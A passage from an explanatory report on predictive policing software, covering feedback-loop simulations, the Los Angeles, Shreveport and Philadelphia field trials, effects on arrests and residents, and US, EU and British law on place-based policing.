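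The loop disappeared when patrols added little to the records. It was weaker, and the results were inconclusive, when the researchers used realistic numbers of crimes based on police data for Hackney, a London borough that they place in Kent. One set of earlier runs had 16,000 crimes a day across 1,600 cells, or ten in every cell, whereas a high-scoring cell in the ETAS example above is expected to have about one crime every eight days. The simulation therefore shows that random crime can start a loop, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen on a real burglary map.

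In their last and most informative test, Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's model on random crime with no police-generated records, and it correctly treated the crimes as background. They conclude that the reinforcement comes from sending police where the model predicts crime. This makes the near-repeat assumption an unlikely cause.

Semsar and colleagues object that this test changed the data, not the model, so it counts against the claim that the model is at fault. They add that sending police to only ten cells would create hot spots even if the model ranked every cell the same. The second objection is less convincing because the paper describes a recording rate that rises gradually with a cell's score, with no cut-off at ten.

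The urn model contains no theory of crime, yet it produces a runaway feedback loop. The Baltimore density maps do not model aftershocks either, and their bias also often grew. So a department that replaced PredPol with a density map because it blamed the earthquake mathematics would still have the feedback loop.

The choice of model affects how the feedback loop develops. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes a simulation built to study feedback loops, using a simplified policing algorithm and not a product in use. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, one case assumed that true crime was the same everywhere but started with skewed records. A probabilistic model kept the original skew, while a machine-learning model with the same parameters sent 100% of the police to one district after 40 weeks. The choice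 of model also mattered in Baltimore, where the three methods used the same city records but divided the officers differently on the first day, before any loop could start.

The Bogotá study and the urn model describe different errors, which explains much of the disagreement. In the Bogotá study, patrols added no records, and the forecast was wrong because victims in some districts did not call the police. That error exists from the first day and need not grow. The urn model describes a feedback loop, which needs a forecast that sends police to places with more records, patrols that create records, and an update that treats those records like any others. Removing any of these stops the loop. Cleaning up the historical data does not, because chance alone can create the first small difference in records. Leaving out incidents that patrols discover stops patrols from adding to the data, and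 the filter corrects the update.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated predictive policing in 105 configurations to find out which settings matter most. The configurations varied the size of the hot spots, how much crime the police learned of inside them, and how much they learned of elsewhere. The study measured unfairness by comparing how many hot spots the model gave each district. Average unfairness rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end.

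The rate at which police learned of crime outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation between runs, while the rate inside them explained about 5% and the size of the hot spots almost none. The researchers suggest keeping some officers outside the marked areas, although police discovered fewer crimes overall in the fairer configurations. For a police chief, this means reliable information from the unmarked streets probably does more to prevent a feedback loop than restraint on the marked ones. Patrols could provide that information, but making it easier for residents to report crime would add to the record without police stopping anyone.

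### Looking for a loop in a real city

No published study appears to have shown a runaway feedback loop in a deployed system. One group of researchers who simulated predictive policing say they know of no real-world data to check simulations like theirs against, and that running a system in every possible configuration to collect such data would be ethically questionable.

The closest thing to direct evidence is The Markup's analysis of PredPol forecasts. The forecasts showed persistent patterns between 2018 and 2021, and many mostly white and better-off areas went years without a single prediction. A runaway feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would accurate forecasts for a city where burglary stays on the same few blocks, as criminologists say it does. The investigation did not test whether patrols had caused the pattern, and PredPol's usual inputs should make a feedback loop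 weak.

The Los Angeles trial also cannot show whether patrols changed later maps, because the software and the analyst used the same crime records. Any extra incidents that officers recorded on days when they used the software's map would also have reached the analyst, so both maps could have shifted in the same way without the comparison revealing it.

A better test would compare the twentieth cell on the list, the last to get a patrol, with the twenty-first. On a typical day the two have almost the same score. If patrols affect later maps, cells that barely made the list should have more incidents that officers discover over the following weeks than cells that barely missed it, and they should be more likely to make the list again. Reports from residents should show a smaller difference, or the opposite one if patrols deter crime.

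A department could measure how patrols change its crime data by using its daily rankings, its patrol logs and crime records that note who first noticed each crime. Few departments could produce all of these, judging by how little patrol data The Markup obtained from PredPol's customers.

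## What patrols in marked places do to crime, arrests and residents

In 2018, after campaigners and residents objected to the LAPD's data-driven programmes, the civilian board that oversees the department ordered a review of them. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) used records from satellite trackers in patrol cars to examine how officers used PredPol's boxes. By then the department used the software only for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles.

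In January 2019, police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. Most were very short.

| Length of visit | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
| More than 1 hour | 195 | 1% |

In nearly three quarters of the visits, officers were probably just driving through or past. The records don't show whether they came because of the map or were on their way somewhere else. Officers spent 1,293 hours in boxes that month, or about two and a half minutes per forecast if Los Angeles had about a thousand forecasts a day, as The Markup later counted.

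Police visits to the marked places were probably too short to deter many thieves. In January 2019 only about one visit in twenty lasted more than ten minutes. In 1995 the criminologist Christopher Koper analysed observations of police at hot spots in Minneapolis and found that officers had to stay about ten minutes to keep a place quiet for longer than a passing car would. The benefit levelled off after about fifteen minutes.

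Even these figures are doubtful. The two boxes where officers spent the most time, the first with 458 visits, both contained police buildings. The trackers recorded five visits of more than ten hours, but the officers' own logs placed the officers elsewhere. A second system relied on officers to enter a code when they reached a box and close it when they left. For 2018 it recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and 9 in Harbor, while the trackers recorded 901 and 373.

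By the second system's count, patrol time in boxes rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018, and vehicle crime fell by 3%. The inspector general declined to conclude that the extra patrol time caused the fall in crime. MuckRock, a news site that specialises in public records, titled its report on the review *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*.

Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told MuckRock that the inspector general's review ignored how the department's programmes affected people's civil rights. The inspector general had reasoned that such short visits were unlikely to affect residents much, and noted that the busiest boxes were in business areas or at police buildings. That is a fair inference about a car that passes in thirty seconds, but officers could have stopped and searched people during the 1,321 longer visits, and the records did not connect those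 visits to particular stops or arrests.

### The Los Angeles field trial

The main evidence that PredPol's maps reduce crime is a field trial in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions. It targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The trial covered a total of 510 days, counting each division separately. Officers received the software's map on 249 randomly chosen days and the analyst's map on the other 261. They did not know that there were two kinds of map.

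By their own records, officers took the maps more seriously then than in 2019. The average visit lasted 20 minutes, and each box received about 31 minutes a day. Some patrol units in Southwest spent nearly 10,000 minutes in boxes over the eight months, while others spent fewer than 1,000. Total time was similar for the two kinds of map, at 617 minutes a day for the software's and 552 for the analyst's. But officers logged these times themselves, and forgetting to log out would have inflated the totals.

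Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the software's map reduced crime by 7.4%. They did not get this figure by comparing crime on the two kinds of day. They fitted a straight line to each:

crimes in the division that day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is the expected number of crimes if officers spent no time in the boxes, and β is the change in that number for each minute they spend there. For the software's map, β was about −0.00098, or roughly one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. The table gives the results for both maps, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

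| Map | Crimes prevented per 1,000 minutes | Fall in crime at average patrol time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.98 | 7.4% | 1% to 14% fall |
| Analyst | 0.47 | 3.5% | 11% fall to 4% rise |

The ranges for the two slopes overlap almost completely. The slopes differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.67, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the software's map reduced crime more than the analyst's did.

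The 7.4% estimate also has a weakness that a larger trial would not have removed. The researchers randomised the maps but not how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had free time, and they have more of it on days when fewer people call the police. If those days also have fewer burglaries and thefts, crime will seem to fall as patrol time rises, even if the patrols do nothing. Mohler and colleagues suggest that incoming calls determined how long officers could stay in a box. Nobody has measured how much this inflates the estimate. The effect could be small, since most calls are not about burglary or car theft.

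Comparing software days directly with analyst days avoids this problem, and the published totals allow this for two divisions. Foothill had 346 target crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. One map may still have been better, because a 4% advantage in Foothill would be only about fourteen crimes, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference. But random assignment is the trial's best feature, and the comparison based on it shows no visible benefit from the software.

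The estimate is also hard to reconcile with how few crimes happen in the boxes. On software days, a little over two target crimes a week still took place in a division's boxes. If the 4.3 prevented crimes would also have happened there, the boxes would have captured about 11% of crime without patrols. They captured only 4.7% in the silent test in Southwest. Either most of the prevented crimes would have happened outside the boxes, or the estimate is too high.

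Patrols could also prevent crime outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues imagine an offender who sees an officer, decides to lie low, and comes out a few hours later to find another officer nearby. They cite research suggesting that the effect of a patrol lasts about two hours. Because they counted crime across the whole division, their method would pick up such benefits. It would also pick up crimes that had moved a few streets away, an advantage over studies that look only at the patrolled blocks. Still, an effect near the bottom of the 1% to 14% range is more believable than one in the middle.

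The projected savings don't reflect any of this uncertainty. Mohler and colleagues estimated that using the software across Los Angeles would save $17.3 million a year in costs to victims, police, courts and offenders, compared with no patrols in the boxes at all. By the same method, the analysts' maps would save $8.2 million.

The 7.4% reduction is for an average of about 617 minutes of patrol a day in the boxes, compared with no patrol there. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to which crime programmes work, rates the trial "Promising", but its summary wrongly describes the figure as a significant reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol compared with analyst-led patrols. A police chief who relied on the summary would think the trial had proved the software better than the department's own analysts.

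### Shreveport's trial of its own forecasts

From June to December 2012, a trial in Shreveport compared crime forecasts with ordinary crime maps. Three police districts received maps from the department's own statistical model, while three similar districts kept using maps of recent crimes. The model divided districts into cells 400 feet wide and coloured a cell orange if the estimated chance of a property crime there in the next month was 40% to 60%, and red if it was higher. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols against property crime. RAND, which evaluated the trial, found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime more than the ordinary maps did.

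One reason could be that the trial was too small. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020) cites RAND's estimate that crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the drop. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a George Mason University database of policing research, classes the Shreveport study as rigorous, with "No evidence of an effect". Because the trial had only six districts, that finding does not show that there was no effect.

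Another possible reason is that the police did not carry out the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the marked cells, but never did. In two districts, which shared a commander, pairs of officers patrolled the cells and did not answer routine calls. In the third, officers patrolled alone, answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime in the three districts fell from 1,316 hours in July to 410 in September because of illness, holidays and competition from other, more attractive overtime work. In the third district, some officers were reluctant to work the summer shifts because few of the available cars had air conditioning.

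In the first four months, property crime in the two districts with the more intensive patrols fell by 35% compared with their control districts, a statistically significant drop. In the last three months, when patrols were rarer, crime rose relative to the control districts, but not significantly. This pattern is consistent with the patrols having worked, but the researchers found the 35% by looking separately at one command and one period, and some such subgroup will often look impressive by chance. Patrol hours had also already fallen by almost two thirds in the fourth month. RAND considered the approach worth testing again but could not say what had caused the drop in crime.

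Officers may also have learned little from the forecasts. The marked cells hardly changed from month to month. On ride-alongs in the more intensive districts, officers looked at a new map and told researchers they already knew where the hot spots were. They thought the benefit came from the extra time to question people and follow up leads.

Those officers' actions in the marked cells are some of the best available evidence on geographic profiling. In the two intensive districts, they looked for people who were breaking minor rules or acting suspiciously. A common example was walking in the middle of the street where there was a sidewalk, which was banned locally and which officers saw as a sign that someone might be looking for houses or cars to rob. They checked the person's name against police databases. Someone with a serious record could be searched and arrested, while others received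 a warning and a polite question about burglaries in the area. Over the seven months, officers in the three districts filled in 786 cards recording stops of people they found suspicious.

Officers could not stop someone just for being in a red cell; they still needed a violation or behaviour that seemed suspicious. But the map helped to determine where a trivial offence would lead to a records check. Officers believed that residents approved, and mentioned that people had begun waving at patrol cars, though the people who waved may not have been the ones who were stopped.

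### Philadelphia's marked cars

In Philadelphia, Taylor and Ratcliffe's team tested a modified version of HunchLab in 20 of the city's 22 police districts. For each shift the software marked three boxes per district, each 500 feet wide. The researchers randomly divided the districts into four groups of five:

- In the control districts, officers had no access to the forecasts.
- In the "awareness" districts, officers could see the boxes and were asked to pay attention to them when they could.
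- In the "marked car" districts, a police car with the usual markings was also assigned to the boxes.
- In the "unmarked car" districts, that extra car had no police markings.

The property crime phase covered the day shift for three months in 2015. Observers who rode along found that officers worked inside the boxes for a large part of the shift, far more than the 31 minutes per box in Los Angeles.

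Marked cars were the only treatment with a promising result. At least one property crime happened in the boxes on 3.3% of days in the control districts and on 1.3% in the marked-car districts, which is 60% lower. The difference was not statistically significant. Five districts over 90 days make 450 district-days, so the percentages represent about fifteen days with a crime in the control group and six in the marked-car group. The rate in the awareness districts was 4.7%, higher than in the control districts. With counts this small, a few burglars could have produced any of these differences.

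Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated that if the marked cars had caused a 60% reduction, the trial would have had a 14% to 25% chance of detecting it, depending on the method. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Pope Francis's visit in September 2015 took up so much police time that the department could not extend the property crime phase, but Taylor and Ratcliffe found that doubling the phase's length would have made almost no difference. More than quadrupling the number of districts would not have been enough on its own either.

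Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated that boxes fifteen times as large, with correspondingly more crime in them, would have given the trial more than an 80% chance of detecting the effect with either method. The calculation assumed that one car could deter crime just as well over the larger area, which is unlikely, but the trial could still have detected much weaker effects. They point out that larger boxes would also bring more residents under police scrutiny. Small boxes affect fewer people but contain so little crime that researchers struggle to tell whether patrolling them does any good.

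Even a clear result for the marked cars would not have shown that the software was useful. The trial did not send cars to boxes chosen by an analyst, so it could not separate the benefit of the forecasts from that of an extra police car. The researchers found some sign that property crime across the marked-car districts fell below its usual range during the trial, but the dip began before the patrols did. They present this finding as exploratory, based on graphs, and not as proof.

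### What hot spots policing adds to the evidence

Far more research exists on patrolling hot spots without forecasting software than with it. CrimeSolutions rates hot spots policing "Effective" for reducing overall crime and "Promising" for violent, property, public order and drug offences. A 2019 review by Anthony Braga and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social programmes, covered 78 tests of hot spots policing. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of them. Where researchers also checked the surrounding streets, crime was more likely to fall there too than to move there from the hot spot.

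The largest experiment had less encouraging results. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Christopher Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. The direct effects were modest, and property crime seemed to move to neighbouring streets, so the city as a whole gained little. The most serious violent crimes may have fallen, but the evidence for this was less certain.

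Displacement matters especially for forecasting software because its main targets are burglary and car theft. A car thief who sees a patrol can try the next street, whereas a fight outside a bar may not happen if an officer is standing there. Los Angeles's boxes could in principle have shifted as thieves moved, but they changed so little from day to day that they would have lagged behind.

The hot spots research also concerns patrols, not ways of choosing where to send them. Most of the tests used fixed places that researchers or police had picked from past crime counts, which a department can do without a forecast. A 2018 report by the National Academies, which Taylor and Ratcliffe quote, found "insufficient rigorous empirical studies" to draw firm conclusions about either crime prediction software or the police tactics that go with it. The Shreveport and Philadelphia trials don't change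 that conclusion, and the Los Angeles trial is the only one of the three with a significant overall result.

Hot spot studies, such as the one of Philadelphia's foot patrols, also typically involve more patrol than the software's users deliver, so they are a poor guide to what happens when officers drive past a forecast location in half a minute.

### Arrests in the boxes

The Los Angeles trial also provides the only randomised evidence on whether the software changes who gets arrested. Brantingham and colleagues went back to the same days and counted arrests for any offence. They reported three main results:

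- The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between software days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes.
- Total arrests did not change in Foothill and North Hollywood, and were slightly lower in Southwest on software days.
- Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as high on software days in all three divisions.

The researchers attribute the doubling to the software's better choice of places, since its boxes also contained more crime. To check this, they divided the arrests in the boxes by the crimes recorded there.

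| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, software's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The difference was statistically significant only in Foothill, where the software's boxes had fewer arrests per crime. This counts against the idea that officers were arresting people just for being in a box. If a box had 100 crimes and ten arrests, and officers then made ten more arrests by searching passers-by for drugs, the rate would rise from 10 to about 18 per 100 crimes, even if each new arrest also added a crime to the records. No division had an increase like that.

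Even if the number of arrests per crime stays the same, residents can still see twice as many arrests on their block.

The study compares the software only with analysts because it included no group of days without directed patrols. If the software and the analysts equally sent too many officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the study would find no difference in each group's share of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell only whether the software made arrests more biased, not whether the arrests were already biased.

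The trial's records could give a better estimate of how many arrests the patrols added in the same kinds of places. The software produced a map every day, even when officers received the analyst's map instead. The researchers could therefore have compared arrests in the software's boxes on days when officers were sent there with arrests in its boxes on days when they were not. The Markup's comparison of marked and unmarked days could not isolate the effect of patrols, because its reporters did not know whether officers had followed the maps.

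Arrests are also a small part of what police do. Brantingham and colleagues cite LAPD figures in which only 1.6% of contacts with the public end in arrest, but their study has no data on stops and searches. Stops could plausibly have risen while arrests stayed level, because officers who stop more people on weaker grounds will find less. Brantingham and colleagues consider this improbable, since the share of stops leading to an arrest would have had to fall, but four in five of the stops of Black people in Lambeth led to no further action.

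Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were founders and directors of PredPol. A random draw had assigned the days to groups years earlier, so they did not choose the groups, and they state the study's main limits. They also limit the result to software that uses reported burglaries and vehicle crimes. If a department forecast offences that depend on officers' discretion, or fed arrests into the model, they think "pessimism may be warranted".

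### What intensive patrols do to residents

The Los Angeles researchers measured crime, patrol time and arrests, but did not ask residents about the patrols. The best evidence on how heavy patrols affect residents comes from New York's Operation Impact. Starting in 2003, the city's police sent large numbers of extra officers, many of them new recruits, to small high-crime areas called impact zones, where they made many stops.

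Joscha Legewie and Jeffrey Fagan, in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth* (2019), studied the school records of more than 250,000 New York children aged 9 to 15. The police created impact zones in different neighbourhoods at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in test scores in neighbourhoods that got a new zone with changes over the same period in those that didn't. Black boys' scores fell after the police surges. The researchers found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic students, which is consistent with police stopping Black boys more often.

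The method assumes that scores in the two sets of neighbourhoods would have followed similar paths without the zones. That may not hold, because police chose places where crime was high or rising, and a rise in violence could itself hurt children's schoolwork. But violence would explain the result only if it hurt Black boys much more than Black girls on the same streets, so policing is the likelier cause. The study cannot separate the effects of being stopped, seeing friends stopped, and avoiding the police on the way to school.

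In a survey of young men in New York, Amanda Geller and colleagues (2014) found more anxiety and symptoms of trauma among those who reported more, and more intrusive, police stops. Other hardships in the men's lives could partly explain this. Juan Del Toro and colleagues (2019) followed Black and Latino boys in their early years of high school and found that those whom police stopped more often later reported more delinquency, whether or not they had broken the law before. If the stops caused this, stops in a marked area could add to the crime they are meant to prevent.

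John MacDonald, Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller (2016) found that Operation Impact slightly reduced total crime, burglary and robbery in the impact zones and increased arrests. Most of the extra stops did not seem to contribute to this reduction. Only stops in which officers had strong evidence of a crime were associated with lower crime, and most stops did not meet that standard. A department could therefore keep much of the benefit of extra patrols while making far fewer stops.

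How far these findings apply to forecasting software depends on what officers do in the boxes. In Los Angeles in 2019, officers typically passed through a box in under a minute, which has little in common with patrolling an impact zone and probably does residents little harm or good. Shreveport was closer to New York because its officers used minor violations to stop people and check their records, but they worked in only three districts and made a few hundred stops a season, far fewer than in New York. A marked box is also much smaller than an impact zone, but most of PredPol's boxes stayed in place for weeks, so the same boys could pass the same patrol on their way to school every day.

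## Laws on policing by place, and decisions to ban or expand it

An American police officer in a prediction box may watch passers-by and speak to them, but people are free to walk on. The officer needs a legal reason to hold someone, even for a few minutes, and a map of high-risk places may help to provide one.

### When a place adds to suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In Terry v. Ohio (1968), the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop someone briefly on "reasonable suspicion", which means specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. A hunch is not enough for a stop, and an arrest requires stronger evidence.

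The main ruling on how much a location can count toward justifying a police stop is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000). In September 1995, four police cars drove into a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. Wardlow, who was standing by a building with a bag, looked at the officers and ran. They cornered him, felt a gun through the bag and arrested him. Five of the nine justices upheld the stop. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that being in "an area of expected criminal activity" is not enough on its own to justify a stop, but that officers need not ignore the location. The stop was justified because Wardlow was in such an area and had also fled without provocation.

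Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four justices in the minority, thought the officer's testimony was insufficient. He pointed out that people run for many innocent reasons, and that some residents of high-crime areas, particularly minorities, may believe that contact with the police is dangerous. If so, running is weaker evidence of guilt in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood than in a quiet one, yet the majority's approach gives it more weight in the heavily patrolled one.

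Being in a high-risk place is weak evidence that a person is an offender. In the earlier ETAS example, cell A had an expected 0.069 crimes a day, about ten times the 0.007 expected in an average cell. If 400 people pass through each cell in a day, and each crime has one offender who is among them, the chance that a given passer-by is an offender is about 1 in 5,800 in cell A and 1 in 57,000 in the average cell.

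Now suppose an officer sees someone looking into several parked cars, and that offenders do this twenty times as often as other people. The odds that this person is an offender rise to about 1 in 290 in cell A and 1 in 2,900 in the average cell. With the forecast, the odds are ten times as high in cell A, but an officer who stopped everyone there who did this would still stop about 290 innocent people for each offender. Judges do not make this calculation, and Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told the National Academies workshop that the Supreme Court has resisted putting a number on reasonable suspicion.

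In his 2012 article *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, Andrew Ferguson expected courts to treat a forecast as one factor among several, as they already treat informants' tips and high-crime areas. A tip needs support from what officers see for themselves, and he argued that a forecast does too, because it is about a place and not a person. On that reasoning, a burglary forecast might add weight to an officer's suspicion of someone climbing out of a back garden with a television, but it should add nothing to a suspicion of a drug sale.

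Ferguson later took a firmer view, arguing at the workshop against counting predicted high-crime areas towards reasonable suspicion at all, according to the National Academies. Joh thought courts would probably allow this, since the test already lets police combine almost any kind of information. She also described an officer who keeps returning to an area after seeing it on several past maps. Because the officer isn't acting on any particular forecast, a defence lawyer would have little to challenge.

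Federal judges debated predictive policing in United States v. Curry (2020), although the case did not involve a forecast. Officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard gunshots near a housing project and stopped several men walking nearby. The appeals court ruled the stop unlawful because the officers had no specific reason to suspect Curry. Judge Stephanie Thacker wrote separately, describing predictive policing as racial profiling on a larger scale. Judge Harvie Wilkinson, who dissented, defended sending officers to hot spots as a way to protect the people who live there.

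### What officers call a high-crime area

The Supreme Court did not define "high-crime area" in *Wardlow*, and two Illinois courts had already disagreed about whether Wardlow was in one. Rehnquist wrote that courts had no empirical studies of what can be inferred from suspicious behaviour, and so had to rely on common sense.

Ben Grunwald and Jeffrey Fagan tested that common sense in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (2019), using records of more than two million stops by New York police between 2007 and 2012. The form for each stop had a box officers could tick to give the area's crime as a reason, so the researchers could compare officers' claims with recorded crime.

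Officers had described almost every block in the city as high-crime at some point, and their claims had almost no correlation with crime rates. The race of the person stopped predicted the claim about as well as the crime rate did, and the racial make-up of the area and the identity of the officer predicted it better. Stops that officers justified this way were no more likely than others to turn up contraband.

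An officer might know about a fight an hour earlier that would not stand out in crime statistics, and ticking a box on a form takes less thought than testifying in court. But neither of these explains the link with race.

This study provides the best legal argument for forecasting software. Twenty boxes cover 1.32% of the Southwest division of Los Angeles, so if the law counted only marked boxes as high-crime areas, officers could not use that label for the rest of the division. Defence lawyers could also check whether a box was marked on the day of a stop, whereas they cannot check an officer's impression of the area.

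The benefit disappears if officers can use either the map or their own judgement, because they could then cite their judgement anywhere and the more official-looking map inside the boxes. A judge might also hesitate to question a computer's ranking, even though moving the grid by 75 metres can change that ranking. No American court is bound by a rule that limits the label to marked boxes.

### Proving discrimination in an American court

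The US Constitution also guarantees equal protection of the laws, but a person who sues under that guarantee normally has to prove that the government meant to discriminate. In Washington v. Davis (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test much more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not make the test unconstitutional. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), it explained that proving intent means showing that officials chose a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

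The Markup's finding that PredPol marked Black and Latino neighbourhoods more often would therefore not be enough to win such a case. The company's refusal to adopt the equal-patrol correction that two of its founders had helped design would not be enough either. Its stated reason was to protect victims, which is a clear example of acting in spite of an unequal effect. The plaintiff would also usually have to sue the city, because the Constitution restricts governments, not software companies.

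Floyd v. City of New York (2013) shows what evidence a successful claim can require. New York police made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. More than 80% were of Black or Hispanic people, who made up about half of the city's population. Officers took no further action after 88% of the stops, and only 1.5% of searches for weapons found one.

The city argued that its stops matched the racial make-up of local crime suspects. Judge Shira Scheindlin rejected that comparison because most of the people stopped had done nothing wrong, and there was no reason to expect innocent people to have the same racial make-up as suspects. She accepted statistical evidence that police made more stops in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, even after allowing for crime. That evidence matters for patrol maps because it separates the effect of an area's crime from the effect of who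 lives there.

Scheindlin then found intent on two grounds. Senior officials had ignored repeated warnings about unconstitutional stops, and the department had a policy of "indirect racial profiling", under which officers targeted groups that appeared often in local suspect data. She appointed a monitor to oversee reforms but did not forbid stops or sending officers to high-crime areas. The city appealed, but a new mayor dropped the appeal in 2014.

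The ruling binds no other court, but its reasoning would apply to a department that told officers to look in the boxes for people who resembled the usual suspects. Plaintiffs would have a much harder case against a department that sent patrols to the same boxes but told officers to stop people only for what they did.

Correcting the racial gap could itself create a legal problem. The equal-patrol model tested on Indianapolis uses residents' race to adjust its scores. American courts apply very strict review to government decisions that use race, whatever the motive. They might more readily accept a department using census data to check its maps than software using race to redraw them.

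Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most police departments. The Justice Department's rules under that law also covered practices with discriminatory effects, although after 2001 only the government could enforce that part. Phil Lukens, a former police chief, told the workshop that Title VI enforcement is necessary if police use predictive software in a discriminatory way. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the rules on discriminatory effects, so a federal Title VI case over predictive software would now need proof of intent.

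Texas's AI law has a similar limit. Since 1 January 2026 it has prohibited developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

### The European ban and what it leaves out

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linking the person to a crime.

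The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exclude location-based forecasts from the ban in principle, because they do not assess a specific individual. One example is a system that scores areas of a city from past crime rates and street maps so that police can decide where to patrol. This closely resembles the products used by American police departments.

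The exemption ends when software uses the score of a place to judge a person. The table gives the Commission's position on four cases.

| What the software does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Scores areas for burglary or knife crime to guide patrols | No |
| Predicts that someone will offend solely from a profile that includes living in a high-crime area | Yes, in principle |
| Predicts terrorism solely from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Presumably |
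| Combines place forecasts with number-plate records of two robbery suspects, against whom police already have verifiable evidence | No |

The word "solely" leaves some room for argument. The Commission accepts that a forecast about a person may be lawful if it is also based on other information, but says this information must be real, substantial and meaningful, so that police cannot escape the ban by adding a token fact.

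The AI Act's ban leaves a larger gap in how officers use the maps. The ban may apply if a program raises a man's risk score because he lives in a marked area. It does not apply if an officer sees the same man outside his home and suspects him because of the map, since no AI system has profiled him. National police law and the EU's ban on discriminatory profiling with police data may still protect him. The European Parliament had wanted a broader ban. Its summary of the position it adopted in June 2023 listed predictive policing based on "profiling, location or past criminal behaviour" among the practices to be banned.

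Maps of places also seem likely to avoid the Act's next level of control, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems to meet standards on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among other things. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) proposed excluding from this category systems that predict the place and time of likely crimes or assign "criminality scores" to neighbourhoods, if they do not profile individuals.

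The draft gives the example of a system that estimates the terrorist threat in a government district. The Commission does not consider this profiling because the estimate applies to everyone there and singles out nobody. Critics of patrol maps object to this same feature, because marking a neighbourhood affects thousands of people without evidence about any one of them. The Commission's arguments do not depend on the maps being fair. Its guidelines on the ban warned that predicting people's behaviour from historical crime data may perpetuate or reinforce bias, and place forecasts can use the same data.

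The European Union amended the Act in 2026 without changing Article 5(1)(d). It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk police systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so software that scores people but falls outside the Article 5(1)(d) ban has until then to comply.

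A less noticed change could help a police force check its map for bias. Those who provide or use AI systems that are not high-risk may now, in exceptional cases, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The new article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in the feedback loop. The force must first show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be sufficient. But the article does not require anyone to look for bias, so a force can choose not to check its map.

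The guidelines are not binding, but the maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to its own public authorities, so a software company may face a larger fine than the police force that uses its product.

### Britain's duty to check

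British police normally need reasonable grounds to suspect a particular person before they search them. But Section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets an inspector or more senior officer authorize police to search anyone in an area for weapons, without suspicion, for up to 24 hours if they reasonably believe that serious violence may take place there. A knife-crime forecast could be part of the officer's reasons for choosing the area. Being in the forecast area would then be enough for a search, which *Wardlow* does not allow in the United States.

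Equality law is stricter in Britain than in the United States. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful even if no one intended that effect, unless the police can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. When Amnesty accused police of profiling people "indirectly", it was using an idea with legal force in Britain. A force that justified unequal patrols as burglary prevention would have to address the weak trial evidence.

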